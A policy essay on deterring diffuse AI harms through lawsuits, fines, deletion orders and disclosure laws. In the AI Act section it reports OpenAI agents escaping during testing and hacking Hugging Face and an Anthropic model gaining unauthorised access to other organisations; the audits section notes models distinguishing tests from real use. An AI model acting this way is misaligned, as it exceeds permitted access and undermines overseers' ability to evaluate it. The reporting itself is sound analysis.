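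In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that case and 12 others to proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The cases had not reached trial by August, when another judge approved the lawyers who would lead them (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix count four more private suits on 14 October, and the organisation behind those suits expects them to join the same proceeding.

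The table lists the main lawsuits and product changes, together with other pressure on the companies.

| Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | News coverage of her son's death | Character.AI announces more protection for minors and a pop-up with a suicide hotline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
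| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | OpenAI introduces reminders to take a break, three weeks before the Raines sue |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and the Senate holds a hearing | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
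| January 2026 | A judge groups the ChatGPT cases | California's law takes effect | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages |

The biggest change was that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s. It did so a year after Garcia sued, but only one day after senators proposed the ban. When it announced the change, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company calling the measures "more conservative than our peers".

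### Why timing does not show that lawsuits caused the changes

The dates alone don't show whether lawsuits, regulators or newspapers led to the product changes. The deaths may also have caused both the lawsuits and the changes. A company that learned a teenager had died after using its chatbot might have changed the chatbot even if nobody could sue.

Some safety work, such as OpenAI's break reminders, had begun before the lawsuits. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it had planned to publish more about its safety work later. The lawsuit may have only made OpenAI announce its work sooner, or it may have led the company to build something it had only vaguely planned.

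There is no good comparison group either. Meta would be the natural choice, since it also offers chatbots to teenagers. In August 2025, it restricted what its chatbots could discuss with them, after Reuters published its internal chatbot rules. The timing suggests that bad publicity can be enough to make a company change, but Meta could also see its competitors being sued and might have acted to avoid being sued itself.

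Companies' statements about their motives are also weak evidence, because a company defending a lawsuit has little reason to admit that the lawsuit made its product safer. Internal emails would be more informative, especially if they showed that engineers had proposed a safeguard, managers had rejected it, and lawyers had revived it after a family sued. The ChatGPT cases may uncover such emails.

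A settlement can make the link between a lawsuit and a company's changes much clearer. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay US states $17 billion in a child safety case and to make sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Because the changes are part of the settlement, we don't have to infer from their timing that the lawsuit led to them, but we still need evidence on whether they make children safer.

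OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update had reduced its chatbot's unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health by 65% to 80%. A study of deterrence needs this sort of measurement, but it also needs a comparison with a company that faced less pressure, and OpenAI compared only its own models before and after the update. A year later, the states suing OpenAI alleged that some of its safeguards were still easy to get around.

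### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, possible lawsuit payments and dealings with regulators had all contributed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even if nobody had sued.

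Bankruptcy also created a privacy problem. The company planned to sell its users' data, and the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Giella. The data include private conversations with children. On 3 December, Dent (2026) reported in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* that the buyer was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a little-known company. Lawsuits can expose users to a new diffuse harm if they push a company that holds millions of private conversations towards a sale.

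## Setting and enforcing fines

A regulator can fine a company without waiting for anyone to sue. If a law required developers to test consumer assistants before release, the regulator would only have to prove that the law applied and that the developer skipped the tests. It would not have to find the 1 million users who bought the wrong part because of the assistant, or show that testing would have helped any one of them. The developer's records would probably be enough evidence.

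Fines normally go to the state, so the users don't get their $30 back. But a large enough fine can make the developer test its AI.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh what they gain against the punishment they expect. If p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation and F is the fine, the expected penalty is p × F. Setting this equal to the harm H gives

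F = H / p

Suppose the spare-part developer has a 10% chance of getting caught. The fine should then be $30 million divided by 0.1, or $300 million. The expected penalty is $30 million, so the developer spends $10 million on testing to avoid it.

A smaller fine would also work here, because testing is cheaper than paying any fine above $100 million. But a regulator seldom knows what a precaution costs, and the developer has reason to exaggerate the cost. If the expected penalty equals the harm, the regulator doesn't need to know the cost, for the same reason that a court doesn't need to know it when setting damages.

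Setting the expected penalty equal to the harm also limits the damage from a badly written rule. Suppose the law required tests that cost $50 million to prevent $30 million of harm, and a developer that skipped them had a 10% chance of being fined. With a $300 million fine, the expected penalty would be $30 million, so the developer would skip the tests and risk the fine, which is better for society. With a $1 billion fine, the expected penalty would be $100 million, so the developer would waste money on the tests.

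Under Becker's formula, the state can save on inspectors by halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine, but only if the company can pay the larger fine. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so at a 10% chance of detection its expected loss is at most $2 million. It would test only if the chance of detection were above 50%, which would put its expected loss above $10 million.

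Legal limits on fines have the same effect. If the most a regulator can impose is $1 million, the developer's expected penalty is $100,000, a hundredth of what testing costs. Even a developer that was certain to get caught would pay the $1 million and save $9 million. **Better detection cannot make up for a maximum fine that is lower than the cost of the precaution.**

### The maximum fines in current laws

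*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines when a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on such models, fails to provide information properly, or doesn't comply with the Commission's other requests.

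The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for serious violations such as using personal data without a legal basis.

American states have set much lower limits. California's SB 53 applies its penalties to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), they can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, or failing to report an incident or follow their own safety framework. The fine depends on the severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties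 to the cost of the computing power used, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

New York followed California. Its RAISE Act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

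The table applies these limits to a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover that commits one violation and has a 10% chance of getting caught.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | $300 million | $30 million |
| GDPR | $400 million | $40 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |

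The European limits on fines are high enough to make testing worthwhile for a developer of this size. The limit of 3% of turnover reaches the necessary $100 million when turnover is about $3.3 billion. For a small developer the limit is €15 million, so with a 10% chance of being fined, its expected penalty is at most €1.5 million.

The American limits may be too low to persuade developers to report incidents, because hiding one may save a developer much more than a $1 million fine would cost it. One defence of the limits is that these laws mostly punish failures to publish, report or follow a plan, which can seem minor compared with the harm itself.

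Counting violations separately can greatly increase a fine. In a California consumer protection case about pelvic implants, a trial court fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each of about 275,000 misleading communications. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of the penalty in 2022. If the spare-part developer had advertised its assistant misleadingly, the fine could be enormous if the court counted every user as a violation, or almost nothing if it counted the whole advertising campaign as one. Failures to file documents under SB 53 are harder to multiply this way.

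### Finding a duty that covers the harm

None of the four laws in the table clearly requires anyone to test whether an assistant recommends the right spare part. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophic risks. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but wasted $30 purchases are unlikely to count as systemic.

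The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems do cover recruitment software, but the EU has delayed them. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, they now begin on 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reports. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

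The GDPR works much better for a person whose résumé is in a training dataset, because a regulator can fine a developer for collecting personal data unlawfully without showing that anyone lost money.

Ordinary consumer law may be the best fit for the spare-part users. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. It could use this power against a developer that misled people about its assistant's reliability. It is less certain whether failing to test the assistant would also count as an unfair practice.

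### Fines that courts annulled

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and without telling people enough about it, ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also objected that OpenAI had not reported a data breach or checked users' ages. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, according to ThePrint. This suggests the fine was high for the company, but not that it was high relative to the harm, since a product can earn little in a country and still use the data of millions of people there.

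In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it is based. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator, even though the alleged violations had happened earlier (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

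Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, data protection law specialists cited by PPC Land, point out that the court did not say whether the Irish regulator could punish conduct from before it took over, and possibly nobody can. They argue that a company from outside the EU could launch a product, wait for investigations to begin, and then set up a subsidiary in the country whose regulator it prefers. A single judge in a court of first instance made the ruling, so higher courts may disagree.

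The same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault or the fine was proportionate. The regulator can reconsider the case. The AI Act also requires intention or negligence, so the Commission will have to assess fault carefully too.

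Regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, but courts have annulled or companies are contesting about €2.8 billion of that, according to Alliance Risk figures quoted by PPC Land. The privacy group noyb, also quoted by PPC Land, says Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines on major companies. That share is low partly because some appeals are unfinished, so it may end up much higher.

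Becker's formula has to allow for these losses. If s is the share of its fines that a regulator can expect to collect, the fine should be

F = H / (p × s)

If the share were 60%, the spare-part developer's fine would have to rise from $300 million to $500 million. Delay also reduces what a fine costs a company. If the company can earn 8% a year on its money, a $300 million fine payable in seven years costs it the same as about $175 million now.

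Courts can at least make sure that a fine can still be collected after an appeal. In 2025, the Rome court suspended OpenAI's €15 million fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount.

### Fines that Clearview never paid

Clearview AI, the face-search company, has left European fines unpaid. Greece's regulator fined it €20 million in July 2022 for unlawfully collecting people's data (Solomon, *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators*, 2025). Italy's regulator fined it the same amount that year. In October, the French regulator also fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop. When Clearview ignored the order, the French regulator added €5.2 million, according to Willkie's *France imposes overdue GDPR penalty payment of €5.2 million upon Clearview AI* (2023). The Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024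 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued (Fortune, 2024).

Noyb puts Clearview AI's unpaid EU fines at more than $100 million, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*. That total excludes a British fine of about $10 million, over which Clearview has lost an appeal.

Clearview never fully launched in Europe, so it has few assets there to seize and few customers to lose. Biometric Update reported that it had not deleted Italians' data either, and that a member of the Italian authority was frustrated by the lack of an international agreement to enforce such fines. The authority hoped an American judge would order Clearview to cooperate. In the formula, s is close to zero for such a company, so raising the fine does not help.

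Noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria instead. A prosecution could threaten Clearview's executives personally, at least if they travel to Europe. American courts have more power over Clearview, which is one reason it had to offer American claimants a stake in the company.

A large developer such as OpenAI or Google, by contrast, has European offices and millions of European customers, so it can delay a fine through appeals but would find it hard to ignore one.

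### The first cases under the AI Act

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. They concern the OpenAI agents that escaped during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily but the office found them insufficient. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests.

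*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal proceedings could open that month. No developer of a general-purpose model has yet had to pay a fine under the Act.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), if the European Commission opens proceedings, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The regulation also gives it five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine and another five to collect it, though steps in the investigation restart the first period.

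The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so a developer can't escape by moving its European headquarters, as OpenAI in effect did in the Italian case. National authorities share enforcement of some other parts of the Act, so there could still be disputes about which authority is in charge of an app that another company builds on a developer's model.

### What regulators can find out

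A regulator has to notice a violation before it can fine anyone. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them work on enforcement. The office prefers to start with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when those are not sufficient. Dialogues are cheaper than litigation and may fix problems sooner. But if a developer faces nothing worse than a dialogue at first, it has little reason to test before the regulator contacts it.

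Small offices also have to choose their cases. The AI Office's first requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. A hacked company is much easier to notice than a million wrong spare parts. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Few spare-part users would know to complain, so a report from an employee who knows the company skipped the tests would be more useful.

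Regulators can also test products themselves. Under the July 2026 rules, the Commission can demand as much access to a general-purpose model as the developer's employees have, including the source code and the model's parameters. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing and make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the company can't see what the evaluators are looking for. Volkswagen showed why this matters when it sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted.

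An ordinary consumer regulator could test a repair assistant without such access by asking it thousands of questions about spare parts through a normal account and comparing the answers with manufacturers' catalogues. That might raise the chance of detection well above 10%. If the chance were 50%, a fine of $60 million would be enough for the expected fine to equal the harm.

### When companies treat fines as a cost of business

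Becker's formula assumes that companies treat fines as a cost of business, and that they still take care if the expected fine is high enough. The common complaint that companies treat fines this way is therefore a complaint that fines are too small or too rare.

In July 2019 Facebook's share price rose after newspapers reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would fine it about $5 billion for privacy violations. The fine was a record for a privacy case and equal to about 9% of the company's revenue the previous year. Investors may simply have been relieved, since Facebook had already warned them to expect a fine of up to $5 billion. But the reaction suggests they did not expect the rest of the settlement to hurt the business much.

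A small fine can make behaviour worse. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents had apparently started to see lateness as a service they could buy. Guilt probably restrains companies less than it restrains parents, so the effect may be weaker for them, but managers could still take a $1 million limit as a sign that lawmakers do not consider the violation serious.

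### Orders to delete or suspend a model

Regulators can also take away what a company gained by breaking the law. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' pictures.

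The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to the spare-part example. Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it had not tested the system's accuracy first. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed or confronted innocent customers. In a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed to stop using such technology for five years and to delete the images and any models built from them. The FTC did not have to work out how much each false match had harmed a customer. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so an order like this is often its strongest sanction.

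No statute caps the cost of having to delete a model, and that cost rises with the model's value. If replacing a model would cost $200 million, a 10% chance of having to delete it is an expected loss of $20 million for the developer, which is more than the cost of testing.

The same feature can make deletion disproportionate. A court or regulator would hesitate to destroy a large language model that millions of people rely on because it contains traces of one person's résumé among trillions of other tokens. The Anthropic book settlement required the company to destroy its pirated files but let it keep its models. Deletion also comes too late if the developer has published the model's parameters, because other people will have copies, or if the developer has already trained a successor on the model's outputs.

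Temporary bans are less drastic and have worked. In 2023 the Garante temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. Within weeks, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, as the Cross-Border Data Forum notes. These changes outlasted the fine. In 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Such threats work only if the company wants to do business in Europe, which is why they had no effect on Clearview.

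Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

For the repair assistant, deletion would be excessive. A sensible order would suspend advice on spare parts until the developer had tested it. Suppose the suspension cost $30 million in lost revenue and the testing cost $10 million. With a 10% chance of such an order, the developer's expected cost would be $4 million, still less than the $10 million it would save by skipping the tests at first. But once the regulator discovered the harm, the order would stop it, whereas a developer that had paid a $1 million fine could carry on as before.

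## Requiring developers to disclose information

A regulator cannot fine a developer for a violation it never hears about, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but usually only after someone has sued. Disclosure laws require every company they cover to produce information before anyone sues, which is most useful to people who do not know they have lost anything.

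### Which records would help

| What someone has to prove | Record that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on a particular text | Searchable index of the training data | Whether the use was unlawful |
| The developer's choices caused the model's mistakes | Test results and a dated log of design choices | What each user would have done with better advice |
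| A group suffered a harm that its members did not notice | Error rates and audits that compare groups | Which members suffered it |

An author would search the index for a passage and learn whether the same words appear in the training data. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace already searches trillions of tokens this way. An exact search would be far more reliable than a membership test, because it would find nearly every training text that the developer had not reworded.

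The log would record which tests the developer considered, what it found, and who decided to release the model anyway. The AI Act will similarly require developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to document their design choices. But that duty starts only in December 2027, and regulators, but not the public, will be able to ask for the documents.

A harm that individuals don't notice has to be measured across the whole group. If recruitment software recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, an auditor can calculate the ratio of the two rates, 0.75, without knowing which women lost out. New York City already requires employers that use such software to publish an independent audit with such ratios. The law covers sex and race but not age, so it would not have helped Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday. Researchers who looked for the audits on employers'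 websites found very few, partly because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law.

Incident reports work for events that somebody notices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. It also proposes a voluntary, anonymised database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Pilots can report near-collisions because they know when one has happened, but nobody at an AI developer would notice if its system recommended one wrong spare part. A reporting rule for small, widespread harms would need a statistical trigger, such as an error rate above 5% on any common type of question.

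### Training-data summaries in the EU and California

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, they must list the main datasets and the websites from which they scraped the most content. A large newspaper might find its website listed, but the writer of an obscure blog probably won't, and a listing doesn't prove that the developer used a particular page.

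California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires less detail. As Popular AI explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), developers must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, when they collected the data, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. They don't have to list individual works. OpenAI's summary names broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A novelist could learn almost nothing from it about whether their books were used. The law also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

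xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block California's training data law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, reasoning that the summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

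The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports California, arguing that courts should be lenient towards laws that make companies publish accurate facts about their products. A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reporting suggests which disclosure requirements that court might allow. It let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risk from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the court treats AI similarly, a duty to publish an assistant's measured error rate would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to estimate how much money its users lost.

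### Safety reports and the Great American AI Act

California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that a company can comply without revealing much. xAI's published plan, for example, describes its practices only in general terms.

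In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would impose similar duties nationwide. It would also require large developers to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists AB 2013 among the laws this would block, and objects that it burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. Product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, privacy and copyright would survive.

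The draft's definition of development is a problem for diffuse harm. The definition, which Bullock quotes, includes evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it is safe enough. A state law that required developers to test repair assistants before release would probably fall under it. The spare-part users would keep their right to sue, which is of little use to them, but lose a rule that might have prevented the harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) makes the related objection that biased models have to be fixed during development because developers control the training data and safety techniques.

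Bullock considers the draft the best federal proposal so far on the risks of advanced AI, but would not pass it with such broad limits on state law. The sponsors seem to have taken the criticism seriously. In July they introduced the part on advanced models separately, and the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would block only state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. AB 2013 would probably survive, since it isn't about catastrophes. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

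The narrower bill could still hinder reporting on small harms. It would bar states from imposing new reporting duties for certain incidents, including the "material failure of a safety mitigation", which need not be catastrophic. A developer could argue that this stops a state from requiring reports of high error rates. The state could try putting the duty on deployers instead, because the bill lets states regulate how companies use AI.

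The federal reports would not cover the spare parts example. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. At $30 each, over 33 million users would have to be misled for losses to reach $1 billion, and those losses would be spread across millions of separate conversations. The June draft left out the words "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the July bill restored them.

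| Law or bill | What developers disclose | Could an author find a particular work? | Could a regulator detect the wrong spare parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, training summary | Main datasets and most-scraped websites | No, but it may give a lead | No |
| AB 2013 | Broad description of the training data | No, and leads are vaguer | No |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic-risk plans, model reports, critical incidents | No | No |
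| Great American AI Act draft | Much the same, plus audits every six months | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Much the same, plus annual audits | No | No |

Current disclosure laws for developers were written to address large catastrophes and to satisfy general curiosity about training data, so they miss small, widespread harms almost completely. New York City's hiring audit requirement comes closer to covering these harms, but it applies to employers rather than developers.

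### Who checks the reports

Disclosure is worth little if companies can leave things out. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A judge was supervising Meta, and its opponents had a strong reason to check the list. A developer that posts a summary on its own website faces much less scrutiny.

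Auditors can help, but the companies they audit usually pay them. Bullock expects that auditors would compete to give developers the least trouble under an Illinois law that has few rules for them. The June draft tackles this with licences and rules on conflicts of interest. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would also protect auditors from being sued over losses caused by a model they had audited. That protection would remove one reason to be thorough. The FRONTIER Act would add another by taking away an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

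Another weakness of audits is that an assistant might be more careful with an auditor's questions than with a customer's. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Checking a random sample of real conversations would avoid this problem, but it would reduce users' privacy.

Outsiders could check a published error rate with fairly few questions. Suppose a developer reports that its assistant names the wrong part 2% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. If a consumer organisation asked 100 randomly chosen questions and complained when six or more answers were wrong, it would catch the false report about 94% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest developer less than 2% of the time.

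### Evidence from factories, restaurants and data breaches

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell substantially in the following years, and the law became a model for disclosure elsewhere. Some companies' share prices dropped when the first figures came out. The economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies with the largest drops later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries, apparently in response to investors' reaction.

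But many factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a company could improve its figures by changing how it estimated them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the large drops companies reported did not always appear in the readings. Some of the reported improvement therefore probably came from changes in reporting. It is also hard to tell how much of the rest disclosure caused, because the duty applied nationwide and other pollution rules were changing too.

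Restaurant hygiene grades once looked like better evidence. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared hospital admissions for food-related illness there and in the rest of California, before and after the change. Admissions fell markedly in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, and inspection scores rose.

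When Daniel Ho and colleagues later repeated the analysis with more data, the apparent benefit of the grades disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, and illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. This is the weakness of difference-in-differences again, since illness in Los Angeles and the comparison counties would have followed different paths even without the grades. The higher inspection scores don't prove that the grades worked either, because inspectors may have become more generous once a single point could determine whether a restaurant kept its A.

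There is somewhat better evidence for laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. Because US states adopted these laws at different times, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission across states and years. They found that reported identity theft fell modestly after the laws took effect. Companies may have improved their security, or customers may have protected themselves after learning of a breach. The study could not easily separate these effects, and its data would miss victims who never reported the theft to the commission.

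A breach letter tells a particular person to do something, such as change a password. The repair assistant's developer could send a similar message to everyone the assistant had advised to buy the wrong part, and those who had not yet opened the box might return the part. But a training-data summary contains nothing that most readers can act on.

Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled malpractice claims to improve medical practice and helped to reduce deaths sharply. That approach depends on people filing claims, and hardly anyone files one for a $30 loss.

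### What disclosure does to fines

For the expected fine to equal the harm, the fine must be the harm divided by the chance of detection. If published error rates raised that chance from 10% to 30%, the spare-part developer's fine could fall from $300 million to $100 million and deter just as well. More companies could pay the smaller fine, and more laws would allow it. But a $1 million maximum would still be far too low to make the developer test.

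The duty to disclose needs a penalty too, or a developer with bad results will keep quiet. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A developer that hid a required report for a year could owe $365 million, so even a 10% chance of getting caught would cost it $36.5 million on average. Daily fines suit concealment because a problem may harm more people the longer a company hides it.

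### Trade secrets, privacy and documents nobody reads

xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. This is plausible for datasets that a company found or built at great expense. It is less convincing for books and websites that other people wrote, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects to xAI treating such material as its own secret. California's lawyers say xAI has not identified a specific secret that AB 2013 would make it publish. A law that required a full list of works would be far more useful to authors, but also easier to attack on these grounds.

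Developers don't need to disclose everything to everyone. An author could search an index for a passage they already have and learn only whether it is in the collection. Regulators could see the log of design choices in confidence, while the public saw only error rates.

A yes-or-no index can still leak personal information. Someone could type in a neighbour's name with the name of a clinic and learn from a match that the two appear together. Requiring users to enter a long passage would prevent most such guesses, but it would also exclude people who don't know how a website presented their details. They might need a separate service that checks their identity first.

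Few users would read these disclosures, but one journalist or consumer organisation that reads the error rates can warn everybody else. If all developers use the same format, a regulator can also compare them at once. Long descriptions in each company's own words are much harder to use.

### When it pays not to look

Requiring companies to disclose what they know may discourage them from doing research. In 2006 a US federal judge found that American cigarette companies had an understanding not to do certain research on smoking and health in their own laboratories. Their lawyers worried that such research could be used against the companies in court.

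The spare-part developer could reason the same way. Suppose the developer is already selling its assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is causing the $30 million of harm. A study that would settle the question costs $1 million. The fine is $300 million, and a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering the harm without the developer's help.

| What the developer does | Expected cost |
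|---|---:|
| Does not study the problem | $15 million |
| Studies it, reports any harm and pays the full fine | $151 million |
| Studies it and illegally hides any harm | $16 million |
| Studies it, reports any harm and pays a reduced fine of $25 million | $13.5 million |

With the full fine, the developer is much better off not looking. The reduced fine makes looking the cheapest choice and lets the developer fix the assistant before more people buy the wrong part. The reduced fine is also still more than the $10 million that testing before release would have cost. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the general argument in the 1990s that a company that reports itself should pay slightly less than the penalty it would expect if it kept quiet.

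The discount works only if the full fine is large. Under a $1 million maximum fine, keeping quiet costs developers so little that no worthwhile discount is possible. Giving developers immunity for whatever they report would also encourage them to look for harms, but they would then have no reason to test before release.

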